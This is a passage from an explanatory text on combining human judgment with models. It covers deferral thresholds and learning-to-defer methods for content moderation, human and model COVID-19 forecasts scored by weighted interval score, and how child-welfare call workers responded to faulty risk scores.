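A simple calculation shows why losing reviewers can raise removals in one category and lower them in another. Suppose that leaving a harmful video up costs 10, removing an acceptable one costs 5, and a review costs 1 and always gives the right answer. If p is the probability that a video is harmful, the expected costs are

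leave it up: 10p

remove it: 5(1 − p)

send it to a reviewer: 1.

Leaving a video up has a lower expected loss than reviewing it if 10p < 1, where p is the probability that the video breaks the rules, so the system leaves up videos with p below 10%. Removing a video has a lower expected loss than reviewing it if 5(1 − p) < 1, so the system removes videos with p above 80%. Under this deferral rule, it sends the rest to a reviewer.

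Without reviewers, the system must either remove a video or leave it up. It removes the video if 5(1 − p) < 10p, which is true whenever p is above one third. Of the videos that used to be reviewed, those with p between one third and 80% are now removed automatically, and those with p between 10% and one third stay up.

The next table applies the rule to two invented groups of 1,000 videos.

| | Each video 50% likely to be harmful | Each video 25% likely to be harmful |
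|---|---|---|
| Removed with reviewers | 500 | 250 |
| Removed without reviewers | 1,000 | 0 |
| Mistakes without reviewers | 500 acceptable videos removed | 250 harmful videos left up |
| Total cost with reviewers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total cost without reviewers | 2,500 | 2,500 |

The first group resembles YouTube, where removals rose and more appeals succeeded. The second may resemble the categories in which Facebook removed less, if Facebook's software was seldom confident enough to act alone. Neither company has published its thresholds, so this is only a possible explanation. The loss is the same size in both groups, but it is harder to see in the second because nobody appeals when a harmful video stays up.

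The thresholds depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If leaving up a harmful video does 20 units of harm instead of 10, as it might for violent extremism, the system without reviewers should remove any video with more than a 5/(5 + 20) = 20% chance of being harmful. The threshold also falls, from 33% to 3/(3 + 10) = 23%, if leaving up a harmful video still does 10 units of harm but dropping strikes and speeding up appeals reduces the harm of a wrong removal from 5 to 3. YouTube's protections for uploaders therefore made it easier to justify removing more videos.

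An appeal is a form of deferral in which the uploader, rather than the software, chooses which case a person reviews. Uploaders often have private information, such as why they made a video, and YouTube needed to review only 325,000 appeals instead of millions of flagged videos. But appeals don't catch harmful videos that the software missed.

### When there are too few reviewers

Most platforms have some reviewers but not enough for every uncertain case, so they should use them where a review saves the most. With the costs above, reviewing a video with a probability of one third saves 3.3 − 1 = 2.3, because leaving it up and removing it both cost 3.3. A review at 15% or 70% saves only 0.5.

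One way to apply this is to weigh the benefit of reviewing a video against the benefit of the other cases the reviewer could handle in that time. As reviewers become scarcer, the cases they would have to set aside matter more, so fewer videos qualify for review.

| Effective cost of a review | Leave up below | Remove above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 80% |
| 2 | 20% | 60% |
| 3 | 30% | 40% |
| No reviewers | 33% | 33% |

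A platform that loses half its reviewers can therefore tighten both thresholds until the number of cases matches the staff it has left.

Whether a video merits review also depends on the size of its audience. A video that is 5% likely to be harmful normally doesn't justify a review, since the expected harm of leaving it up is only 0.5. If it has 100 times the usual audience and either mistake does 100 times as much harm, the expected harm of leaving it up is 50, which easily justifies a review. Facebook moved toward this kind of ranking in 2020. Rosen said its software had begun ranking content for reviewers by likely severity, and that the company wanted them to spend their time on the most harmful or most widely seen posts.

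### Learning to defer

The calculation so far assumes that reviewers are always right. If they are wrong in 10% of cases, whether or not the video is harmful, the expected cost of a review rises to 1 + 0.1 × [10p + 5(1 − p)]. A video is then worth reviewing only if the probability that it is harmful is between about 16% and 64%, rather than between 10% and 80%.

Reviewers also judge some videos more accurately than others. Suppose two videos are each 50% likely to be harmful, so removing either one carries an average loss of 2.5. One is in a language the reviewers speak well, and they judge such videos correctly 95% of the time. The other is in a dialect that few of them understand, and they are right only 60% of the time. If a mistake carries an average loss of 7.5, the expected loss from a review is 1 + 0.05 × 7.5 ≈ 1.4 for the first video and 1 + 0.4 × 7.5 = 4 for the second. Only the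 first should go to these reviewers, but a rule based only on p, the probability that a video is harmful, treats both the same way.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed training a system to take such differences into account, which they called learning to defer. For each past case, the system needs the correct answer and the person's answer. It learns its own predictions and its deferral rule together by making the following total as small as possible:

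Σ [(1 − s) × model's loss + s × (person's loss + cost of asking)].

Here s is 1 if the system defers the case and 0 if it decides the case. Training can then focus on cases where people do badly, since the model's mistakes on deferred cases no longer count. In tests with simulated decision-makers, the method could make the combined decisions more accurate and fairer than those made with a rule based only on the model's uncertainty.

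The total is difficult to minimize directly because s jumps from 0 to 1. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, solved this by treating "defer" as one more label that the model can choose, alongside "remove" and "keep". For each past case, the model assigns a share q to each label, with the shares adding up to 1, and its loss is

−log q(correct label) − [1 if the person was right, otherwise 0] × log q(defer).

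The model therefore gains from giving a high share to the correct label and, whenever the person was right, from giving a high share to "defer". Let r be the probability that the person is right about this kind of case. With enough data, the shares become

q(label) = P(label) / (1 + r) and q(defer) = r / (1 + r).

"Defer" has the largest share exactly when r, the probability that reviewers are right about a video, is larger than the probability of the most likely label. If the model is 70% sure that a video is harmful and reviewers are right about such videos 90% of the time, the shares are 37% for "remove", 16% for "keep" and 47% for "defer", so the video goes to a reviewer. If reviewers are right only 60% of the time, the shares are 44% for "remove" and 38% for "defer", so the system removes the video. This version ignores the cost of a review and treats removing a harmless video as just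 as bad as keeping a harmful one. One experiment used simulated reviewers and tweets that the system had to sort into hate speech, offensive language or neither.

A real platform would have trouble getting the training data. Its record of what is harmful consists mostly of reviewers' decisions. If it uses the same decision as both the correct answer and the reviewer's answer, reviewers will never appear to make mistakes. It would need a second opinion on a sample of cases, perhaps from more senior reviewers.

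### How distribution shift breaks the rules

As with the sepsis alerts, the thresholds work only if the probabilities are well calibrated. Suppose a new kind of dangerous video appears, such as one promoting a false cure for a new disease. The classifier gives these videos a 5% probability of being harmful, but the true figure is 40%. The system leaves them up without review, at an average loss of 4 per video, when reviewing them would have meant a loss of 1.

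The mistake can also perpetuate itself. If a platform trains its classifier on reviewers' decisions, and reviewers see only videos with uncertain scores, the platform collects no examples that would correct the 5% estimate. Having fewer reviews makes this worse. According to Pérez, Varun Reddy, a policy manager at Facebook, said in February 2021 that its AI learns from human moderators and that having fewer of them had affected the AI's effectiveness over time.

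A shift in what people upload can also send reviewers more cases than they can handle. Suppose a platform receives a million videos a day and sends 5% of them to reviewers, who can check 60,000 a day. If a new topic makes the classifier unsure about another 10%, reviewers receive 150,000 videos a day, and the backlog grows by 90,000 a day to reach 630,000 after a week. Leaving these videos up until they are reviewed gives the harmful ones more time to do damage, but removing them penalizes uploaders who did nothing wrong.

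Another weakness of learning to defer is that it also relies on past data about people. A system may have learned that reviewers are right about 95% of health videos. When a new disease appears and the official advice changes from week to week, they may be right about only 65%, but the system will keep deferring to them as often as before. The reviewers may also change, for example if a company hires replacements during a lockdown.

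A platform can guard against some of this by sending reviewers a small random sample of all videos, whatever their scores. If the classifier gives a group of videos a 5% probability of being harmful, and reviewers find that 80 of a random 200 from that group are harmful, the platform can correct the estimate to about 40% within a day. The sample uses scarce reviewing time on mostly harmless videos, so a platform may be tempted to cancel it in a crisis, when it is most valuable.

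### Research on calibration and capacity

Even without a shift, Mozannar and Sontag's method can give badly calibrated estimates of how often a person is right, as Verma and Nalisnick (2022) showed in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*. Rearranging the formula above gives r = q(defer) / (1 − q(defer)), so if the model gives "defer" a share of 60%, the reviewer's estimated accuracy is 150%. Verma and Nalisnick instead use a separate yes-or-no classifier for each label and for the reviewer, which keeps every estimate between 0 and 1.

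*Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that can work with changing reviewers. It uses a small sample of a new reviewer's decisions to adjust when it defers to that person, without retraining. This would help a platform with many replacement reviewers, provided that someone could quickly establish the right answers for the sample.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) tested a method for assigning suspected fraud cases to teams of simulated analysts, who could each handle a limited number. Assigning all the cases together, instead of one at a time, lets a system save its best analysts for the cases that need them. The method reduced the cost of mistakes by an average of 8.4% compared with the alternatives tested.

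In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) studied the problem closest to YouTube's. They criticize fixed thresholds for not accounting for how uncertain the classifier's estimates are or how many posts are already waiting for review. Their algorithm sends a post to reviewers if the expected benefit justifies lengthening the queue, and also sends some posts so that the reviewers' decisions can improve the classifier. On datasets of online comments, it made substantially fewer mistakes than fixed thresholds. Their model lets the flow of posts and the number of available reviewers change over time but assumes that the relation between a post's features and its harm stays fixed, so it fits a sudden loss of reviewers better than concept drift.

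### Moderation in 2025 and 2026

YouTube still describes a deferral rule much like the one above. In its explanation of content review, the company says its software may act alone when it is highly confident but usually flags a video for a trained reviewer. It also says that a person reviews every appeal. Some uploaders doubt this, and in November 2025 they reported rejections within minutes of appealing, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Quick rejections are reason for suspicion, but they don't prove that no person reviewed the appeal, because a reviewer may need only a minute for a short video.

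Meta, Facebook's parent company, is moving much more of its content review to AI. In June 2026 it said that AI already did half of this work, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) describes the goal as moving more than 90% of the review workload for specific kinds of content to AI by the end of the year. This could replace a smaller share of the staff than Hutchinson's title suggests, since the remaining cases may be the ones that take longest.

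Meta says that in its latest tests, its newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing against violating content, and found 10% more violations. But *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarizes a Guardian report in which employees said the systems often miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and take down posts that should stay up. Some teams have lost half or two-thirds of their staff, according to a Guardian passage quoted in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026).

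Both accounts could be true, because Meta's figure is an average. Suppose people make 80 mistakes in common languages and 20 in rarer ones. If AI makes 56 and 31, the total falls by 13%, but mistakes in the rarer languages rise by more than half. A deferral rule that sends cases to people where they do better than AI would keep reviewers for those languages. Outsiders could judge whether Meta does this only if it published its results by language.

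In 2020, EFF asked platforms to make their shift to automation temporary. In July 2026, York and McSherry (2026), writing for EFF in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, accepted that it was not. The same month, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that Meta's systems were deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that AI often handled the appeals too. This weakens the safeguard YouTube kept in 2020, which was human review of appeals. If the system that decides an appeal learned from the same data as the one that deleted the account, it is likely to repeat the mistake, and the owner's explanation may never reach a person who could understand it.

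## People and models forecasting COVID-19 cases and deaths

Nobody had forecast COVID-19 before 2020, so people and models both started with little to go on, unlike content reviewers and demand planners, who had years of ordinary cases behind them when conditions changed. Researchers could compare people with models because both sets of forecasts were submitted in advance in the same format, and official counts followed within weeks. In Germany and Poland, people forecast cases better than a combination of models did, but deaths worse. A later British study found that neither people nor models were clearly better.

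People do not always forecast a new disease better than models do. *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2022) cites work by Farrow and colleagues in which people beat computer models at forecasting two American flu seasons. People did slightly worse than the models on an outbreak of chikungunya, a disease then almost unknown in the Americas.

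### Scoring a forecast with a range

A hospital preparing for next month needs to know how high cases might go, as well as the most likely number. Epidemic forecasters therefore make probabilistic forecasts, which usually consist of a median and several intervals. An 80% interval of 80,000 to 120,000 cases means the forecaster sees an 80% chance that the count will fall in that range.

The weighted interval score (WIS) measures how good such a forecast was. For a single interval with limits l and u,

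interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × distance from the outcome to the interval.

Here α is the probability that the forecaster left outside the interval, which is 0.2 for an 80% interval. The distance is zero if the outcome falls inside. For a forecast with median m and K intervals, and an outcome y,

WIS = [½ |y − m| + Σ (α/2) × interval score] / (K + ½).

Lower scores are better. In this invented example, two forecasters both give a median of 100,000 cases, but one gives a narrower 80% interval.

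| | WIS if 105,000 cases occur | WIS if 130,000 cases occur |
|---|---|---|
| Interval of 80,000 to 120,000 | 4,300 | 19,300 |
| Interval of 60,000 to 140,000 | 7,000 | 15,300 |

In the second column, the narrow interval misses by 10,000 cases. Its interval score is 40,000 + 10 × 10,000 = 140,000, so the WIS is (15,000 + 14,000) / 1.5, or about 19,300. Forecasters get the best average score by reporting what they believe, because the WIS penalizes both needless caution and overconfidence.

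### The crowd in Germany and Poland

The German and Polish Forecast Hub collected weekly COVID-19 forecasts from research teams. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* covers the hub's first ten weeks, when thirteen teams took part. Bosse and colleagues added forecasts made directly by people. For 21 weeks, from October 12, 2020 to March 1, 2021, volunteers used a web application to forecast national cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead.

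The crowd had only 32 participants, 17 of whom called themselves experts in forecasting or epidemiology. The researchers had recruited most of the participants from their own modeling center in London. A typical crowd forecast combined predictions from six people. Most participants dropped out after one week, and the only two who took part every week were study authors.

The researchers compared the crowd with two models of their own, which they did not adjust by hand. The renewal model assumed that the virus would keep spreading at its current rate. The convolution model forecast only deaths, which it calculated from earlier cases. They also compared the crowd with an ensemble, the median of the other models in the Hub (five on average). The table shows each method's WIS two weeks ahead, divided by the ensemble's.

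| | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| Renewal model | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| Convolution model | not used | 1.22 |
| Ensemble of other models | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The crowd's average score for cases was 11% better than the ensemble's, and the crowd scored better at all four forecast horizons. The ensemble scored better for deaths at every horizon, though the results for deaths start only in mid-December, when the convolution model became available.

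The crowd did well on cases largely because it avoided very large errors. In November 2020, German cases stopped rising, and every method forecast far too many. The renewal model overshot most because it extended the earlier exponential growth. People adapted fastest and the ensemble slowest. Bosse and colleagues suggest that participants may have known about the partial lockdown that began on November 2 and the stricter testing rules of November 11. This would have given them information that was not in the past case counts.

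But people were badly overconfident. Their 90% intervals contained the true number of cases only 55% of the time two weeks ahead, and 38% of the time four weeks ahead. Their medians were good enough to outweigh this in the score. Bosse and colleagues propose widening people's intervals afterward, or showing people a model's forecast first to help them judge how uncertain to be.

Adding both the crowd and the renewal model to the Hub's ensemble made its two-week forecasts about 10% better for cases and about 1% worse for deaths. The convolution model would have improved the ensemble's death forecasts even though it was less accurate on its own, much as EDF's Saturday model helped a weighted average.

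### Why deaths were different

Deaths follow cases by several weeks, so a model can calculate many future deaths from cases that have already occurred. Suppose 2% of people with a reported case die, half of them two weeks after the report and half three weeks after. Then

deaths in a week = 0.02 × (½ × cases two weeks earlier + ½ × cases three weeks earlier).

With 100,000 cases two weeks earlier and 80,000 three weeks earlier, the result is 1,800 deaths. Someone forecasting deaths two weeks ahead already has both case counts, but someone forecasting four weeks ahead must forecast them first.

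The German and Polish results fit this explanation. The convolution model forecast deaths better than the crowd one and two weeks ahead, but worse three and four weeks ahead. The renewal model, which forecast deaths from past deaths alone, did worst. Bosse and colleagues conclude that people may be good at anticipating trends that are hard to model but lack a sense of the exact relation between cases and deaths. No similar early signal exists for cases, which depend on what people and governments do next.

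### Forecasting the reproduction number

In the summer of 2021, the researchers tried dividing the work between people and a model. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2024) describes a public tournament with small cash prizes that ran for 13 weeks from May 24. Participants could forecast cases and deaths directly, as before, and could also forecast the effective reproduction number R, the average number of people each infected person infects. Cases rise when R is above 1 and fall when it is below 1.

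The model then turned R into infections with the renewal equation, which *Real-time estimation of the epidemic reproduction number* describes as one of the most common tools for estimating R:

Iₜ = Rₜ × (w₁ Iₜ₋₁ + w₂ Iₜ₋₂ + w₃ Iₜ₋₃ + …).

Iₜ is the expected number of new infections on day t, and the weights w, which add up to 1, describe how long it takes one person to infect the next. *Forecasting COVID-19 cases in US states using reconstructed incidence data* uses weights that give an average of 4.8 days. Suppose half of all transmission happens after four days and half after six. If 1,000 people became infected four days ago and 800 six days ago, the weighted sum is 900. Multiplying it by an R of 1.2 gives 1,080 new infections today, and an R of 0.8 gives 720.

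A small error in R causes a forecast error that grows quickly. If everyone passes the virus on after exactly five days, 1,000 infections become 1,000 × 1.2⁴ ≈ 2,070 after 20 days when R is 1.2. A forecaster who guessed 1.3 would expect about 2,860, which is 38% too many.

Each participant supplied weekly values of R, with their uncertainty, for the next four weeks and the previous two. The past weeks were included because recent infections take time to appear in reported cases. Participants started from the software's estimate and changed it if, for example, they expected the end of restrictions to speed up transmission. The model supplied the timing of infections, testing delays and differences between weekdays, and converted cases into deaths. As when a planner is asked only for an adjustment, people contributed the information that past data are least likely to contain.

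The next table compares the methods' two-week-ahead forecasts with those of the European Forecast Hub's ensemble, whose score is set to 1.00. The ordinary WIS depends mostly on the weeks with the highest counts, so the researchers also calculated it from the logarithms of the counts, which gives errors of the same proportion more similar weight whether counts are high or low.

| | Cases | Cases, log scale | Deaths | Deaths, log scale |
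|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct forecasts | 1.03 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Forecasts through R | 1.20 | 0.93 | 2.10 | 1.98 |
| Both together | 1.05 | 0.91 | 1.06 | 0.97 |

The ranking of case forecasts depends on whether they are scored on the ordinary scale or the log scale. Forecasts derived from R were too high around the July peak, which greatly worsened their score on the ordinary scale. The Hub's ensemble tended to forecast lower numbers, which helped it at the peak but worsened its log-scale score when cases were rising. The comparison also understates any difference between the human forecasts and the Hub's ensemble, because the ensemble included the combined human forecast.

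Forecasting deaths through R clearly failed. The model assumed that the ratio of deaths to cases would stay as it had been over the previous four weeks, but vaccination was spreading, the Delta variant was replacing earlier ones, and the European football championship had probably shifted infections toward younger people. This was concept drift, since the same number of cases now led to a different number of deaths. Participants forecasting R could not see the deaths their values implied or change the ratio. Those who forecast deaths directly could account for such changes, and they beat the ensemble on the ordinary scale. The models' advantage in forecasting deaths may therefore depend on a stable relation between cases and deaths, although thirteen weeks of steadily rising deaths are weak evidence for this.

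Participants could preview the case numbers their R forecast implied, so some may have adjusted R until the case curve looked right. Those participants would in effect have been forecasting cases directly.

### Pooling experts and crowds

Human forecasts were available before most models. McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed American experts in infectious disease modeling 13 times between February and May 2020. About 19 experts answered each survey. The researchers combined their answers in a linear pool, which averages the probabilities that experts give to each outcome:

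f(x) = [f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_E(x)] / E.

The German and Polish crowd forecast instead averaged the limits of people's intervals. Suppose one expert expects 10,000 to 20,000 cases and another expects 40,000 to 50,000. A linear pool gives each range half of the probability. Averaging the limits gives 25,000 to 35,000, a range that neither expert considers likely. A linear pool widens when experts disagree, but an interval with averaged limits is only as wide as the experts' own intervals are on average. Averaging the limits may be one reason the German and Polish crowd forecast was so overconfident.

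In the first four surveys, the pooled median for cases at the end of the week was on average 51% below the number later reported. In the other nine, the average difference was only 2.5%, though errors in opposite directions can cancel out in such an average. The pooled 90% intervals contained the reported number all 13 times, but they were less reliable than this suggests. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, point out that in mid-March the experts' 80% interval for cases by March 29 was 10,500 to 81,500, while the true number was 139,061. This forecast was for almost two weeks ahead, further than the weekly ones.

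In *Chimeric forecasting*, McAndrew, Codi and colleagues (2022) combined forecasts from people and models. Between January and June 2021, they collected forecasts of American cases and deaths from 68 members of the forecasting site Metaculus and 323 members of a similar site, Good Judgment Open. Individual people usually scored worse than individual models, but the people's forecasts, when combined, were about as accurate as the models' combined forecasts. Combining people and models gave better forecasts of cases than models alone, but not clearly better forecasts of deaths.

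The average person had missed 71% of the forecasts by the models' deadline, compared with 34% for the average model. The researchers estimated the missing answers from the available ones, for example by using the median. A simpler combination, which gave equal weight to everyone who had answered every time, also beat the models on cases, so the improvement is less likely to have come from how the researchers filled the gaps. Still, they had only six forecasts of cases and six of deaths, all from months when both were mostly falling.

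McAndrew and colleagues recommend asking people to forecast cases and using a model to calculate deaths from their forecasts. The British results suggest that someone should also be able to update the ratio of deaths to cases.

### Turning points

Models did worst when the trend was about to change, which is when hospitals most need forecasts. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of American cases. During the growth phases of three waves, the models' 95% prediction intervals contained the true number less than half the time. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021 after repeated failures of this kind. Only 3 of the 26 models included changes in social distancing and other behavior during the forecast period.

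People have not shown that they can foresee turning points either. In Germany they reacted faster than the models once the trend had changed, but in Britain both people and models overshot the July 2021 peak. Models can sometimes anticipate a turn. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia’s pandemic response* reports that a combination of models correctly predicted a new rise caused by later Omicron variants while cases were still falling. The same combination had predicted the first Omicron peak one to two weeks too late.

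Local knowledge should help most where a model has little data. Munday, Rosello and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, tested this near the end of an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Between November 2019 and March 2020, they interviewed 15 experts, most of whom had been in the outbreak area. Each expert spread 20 chips, each worth a 5% probability, across possible numbers of cases in a district for the coming month. The researchers compared these forecasts with those of two models that used past cases, population and distance.

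Overall, the experts' average forecast was about as good as the models'. The experts overestimated the chance that a district would have at least two cases and underestimated the chance of 20 or more. In January they gave no chance of more than 20 cases in the district of Beni, which then had 22. But they largely expected that there would be no cases in March, when both models did badly. The experts also had older information, because some interviews were held up to two weeks before the month began. Munday and colleagues suggest that people may be better at forecasting a single series than at predicting where a disease will spread. *Machine learning for data-centric epidemic forecasting* (Rodríguez, Kamarthi and colleagues, 2024) also lists complex spatial patterns as a weakness of expert forecasts.

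### Few volunteers and thousands of forecasts

The British tournament attracted 90 participants but, as before, most submitted one forecast and left. The researchers themselves made 22% of all the forecasts. Volunteers who choose to forecast an epidemic, especially those who stay, may be better at it than the staff a health agency could assign. But most participants in the German and Polish study lived in the UK, so people with more local knowledge might have done better.

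None of these studies separates human judgment from models. Participants could consult any model they liked, and modelers often adjust a model when its output looks implausible. The studies also ran for short periods, while the Forecast Hubs collected model forecasts for years.

Effort is a more basic limit on human forecasting. Forecasting cases and deaths in two countries for each of the next four weeks takes 16 forecasts a week, but forecasting cases alone in all 3,143 American counties takes 12,572. At one minute each, that is about 210 hours a week for each participant, and a crowd needs several. Health agencies could reserve people for national totals, or for places where they know something has changed.

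A good human forecast can also be the wrong input for a policy decision. If a minister is deciding whether a lockdown is necessary, a forecaster who expects the minister to order one will predict few cases, and the minister may then conclude that no lockdown is needed. Bosse and colleagues note that it may be hard to get people to leave such expectations out of their forecasts. A modeler can exclude them by keeping R constant.

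### Language models as epidemic forecasters

Language models could produce thousands of forecasts while using news that case counts do not contain. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) tested them on 464 Metaculus questions about many kinds of events. The best models appeared to beat the site's general crowd but did significantly worse than a group of experts. Those models are now more than a year old, so the gap may have narrowed or closed.

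AI can also write the forecasting model. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes a system that wrote programs to forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 US jurisdictions. Fourteen of its approaches had a better average weighted interval score (WIS) than the official ensemble from the Forecast Hub, which the CDC coordinates. This is impressive because ensembles had been among the hardest forecasts to beat. But the test was retrospective and covered only three forecast dates, too few to show how the programs would handle a new wave.

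Other researchers give the language model the context directly. According to *Human Mobility in Epidemic Modeling* (2025), PandemicLLM turns data about each American state into a text of about 300 words and predicts a category for the trend in hospitalizations. A category is less useful than a number to a hospital deciding how many beds to prepare. *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) instead uses language models to represent changes in people's behavior, which most of the American case models had left out.

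*Auditable Context-Aware HFMD Forecasting with Structured LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system for forecasting hand, foot and mouth disease, a common childhood infection. The system divides the work much as the British tournament did, but a language model replaces the participant. One language model rates the expected effect of current events on transmission from −1 to 1. A second combines this rating with past case numbers to produce a forecast and an uncertainty score, which a fixed procedure converts into probabilities. A health official can inspect the rating before using the forecast, but a rating of 0.4 is harder to check afterward than a forecast of R, which researchers can compare with later estimates from reported cases.

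## Whether people notice wrong predictions: child-welfare screening and experiments

People usually have to suspect that a prediction is wrong before they can correct it. Michigan's nurses could tell that they were getting too many sepsis alerts, but a single wrong risk score looks like a correct one. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study how trained staff responded to wrong scores. The staff often made the decision that the correct score would have supported, though it is unclear whether they knew that the score was wrong. Volunteers in experiments, who had less information and less experience, did worse.

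### A fault in Allegheny County's risk scores

Workers at Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which rates each report from 1 to 20. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how the tool works. One model estimates the chance that the authorities will place a child outside the home, and another the chance that someone will report the child again. The tool converts both estimates to the 20-point scale and displays the highest score for any child in the report. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", and workers need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

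The fault affected the model's inputs because some database queries wrongly returned zero when the software looked up a family's history during a call. A family with four earlier reports might appear to have none. De-Arteaga and colleagues do not report who discovered the fault. They measured its effect by recalculating the inputs later and comparing the corrected score with the one workers had seen. Some recalculated inputs differed from the originals for an ordinary reason, such as a change in who was suspected of harming the child. Most of the displayed scores were correct or nearly so.

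Unlike the pandemic, this was a fault in the inputs rather than a change in the world. The relation between a family's history and a child's risk had stayed the same, so repairing the queries was enough to fix the scores. Workers could also still look up the correct history in the county's records, whereas a forecaster in March 2020 had no correct data to consult.

### What the call workers did

The researchers compared decisions from January 2015 to July 2016, before the tool was in use, with later decisions up to December 2017. They excluded reports with no score, reports the county was legally required to investigate, and reports about families already under investigation, which left 11,802 reports.

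The workers did use the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, probably because the county had a fixed number of investigators, but they chose different reports. Among reports whose correct score called for the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. They also often went against the tool's score, and did so more often when the score was wrong.

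| What workers saw | Correct score | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory label | All reports with the label | 66% |
| Mandatory label | Too low for the label | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | Higher than shown | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | Same as shown, or lower | About 30% |

Workers compensated better for scores that were too low than for scores that were too high. They investigated about the same share of reports that should have had the mandatory label whatever score they saw, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low. When a score was too high, their decisions differed clearly only in the top range.

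The investigations suggest these departures were sensible. After a worker accepts a report, a social worker visits the family and decides whether to open a case. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15% of the others.

### Did the workers notice the errors?

A worker who sees a score of 12 might check the family's records, find four earlier reports and conclude that the score is wrong. Another might judge the family from the call and the records without paying much attention to the score. Both would make the same decision, but only the first would have noticed an error. The steady rate of investigation among the highest-risk families fits the second explanation at least as well as the first. Researchers would have to interview workers, or record when workers opened a family's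 file, to tell the two explanations apart.

Workers also seem to have compensated for wrong scores without identifying the fault that caused them. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs. A worker who saw "earlier reports: 0" when the file listed four would have had a specific error to report. However, the researchers also suggest that workers might have trusted the displayed inputs and stopped checking the file.

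The data have other limits. The corrected score is only a model's estimate of risk. Social workers visited only the families that call workers had chosen, so nobody knows how many of the rejected reports deserved a visit. A social worker who reads the same file as the call worker may open a case for the same reasons the call worker chose the family, so the two judgments may not be independent.

Automation bias can cause errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which a person acts on a false warning. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people ignore a useful tool after seeing it make mistakes. Allegheny's workers avoided both extremes. According to research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, automation bias is more likely when a task is complex or time is short, and less likely when people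 must answer publicly for their decisions.

The researchers think it helped that workers in Allegheny could hear the call and read the county's records, and that they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. New employees who have always had a score in front of them may be less able to decide without it. The study examined past decisions, so the researchers could not vary these two conditions to see which mattered.

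### Experiments with unfamiliar cases

Experiments make it easier to study how people rely on models under covariate shift, the subject of *You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021), because researchers choose which cases the model has never seen. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) did this with three tasks in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*. In one task, participants predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release, and in another, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. The researchers trained the models for these tasks only on defendants aged at least 25 or 26, depending on the task, so younger defendants were unfamiliar. In the third task, participants read a short biography and chose among five professions, and the unfamiliar cases were biographies of fewer than 281 characters.

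Each task had 1,296 participants, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and divided into six equal groups. Each participant judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. One group had no help from the model, and the others saw its predictions and explanations during training or during both training and the test. The table shows how accurate people and models were on their own.

| | Familiar cases: people | Familiar cases: model | Unfamiliar cases: people | Unfamiliar cases: model |
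|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial violation | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

On familiar cases, people helped by the model were less accurate than the model alone in all three tasks. On unfamiliar cases the gap was smaller, but no group did significantly better than the model, and in the profession task every group still did significantly worse.

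In the two crime tasks, the gap narrowed because the model's accuracy fell more than people's did. On pretrial violations, the model's accuracy fell by 13.4 percentage points and unaided people's by 5, leaving both not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

Liu and colleagues also found that participants in the crime tasks agreed with the model's wrong predictions less often when the cases were unfamiliar. They take this to mean that people may be better at detecting a model's mistakes on such cases. But in the pretrial task, the same was true of participants who never saw the predictions, so they can't have been detecting mistakes and must have reached different answers from the same facts. On unfamiliar pretrial cases, people who saw the predictions during the test made the same mistakes as the model more often than people who had no help, which is consistent with automation bias.

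The researchers had hoped that interactive explanations would help. Participants could change a defendant's age or number of arrests, for example, and watch the prediction change. This did not make them more accurate or better at rejecting wrong predictions than a fixed explanation did, although in the crime tasks they were more likely to call the help useful. It may also have reinforced their prejudices. In the reoffending task, participants with interactive explanations were more likely to name race and sex among the main influences on their decisions. (Race did carry some statistical information in those data, as the researchers acknowledge.)

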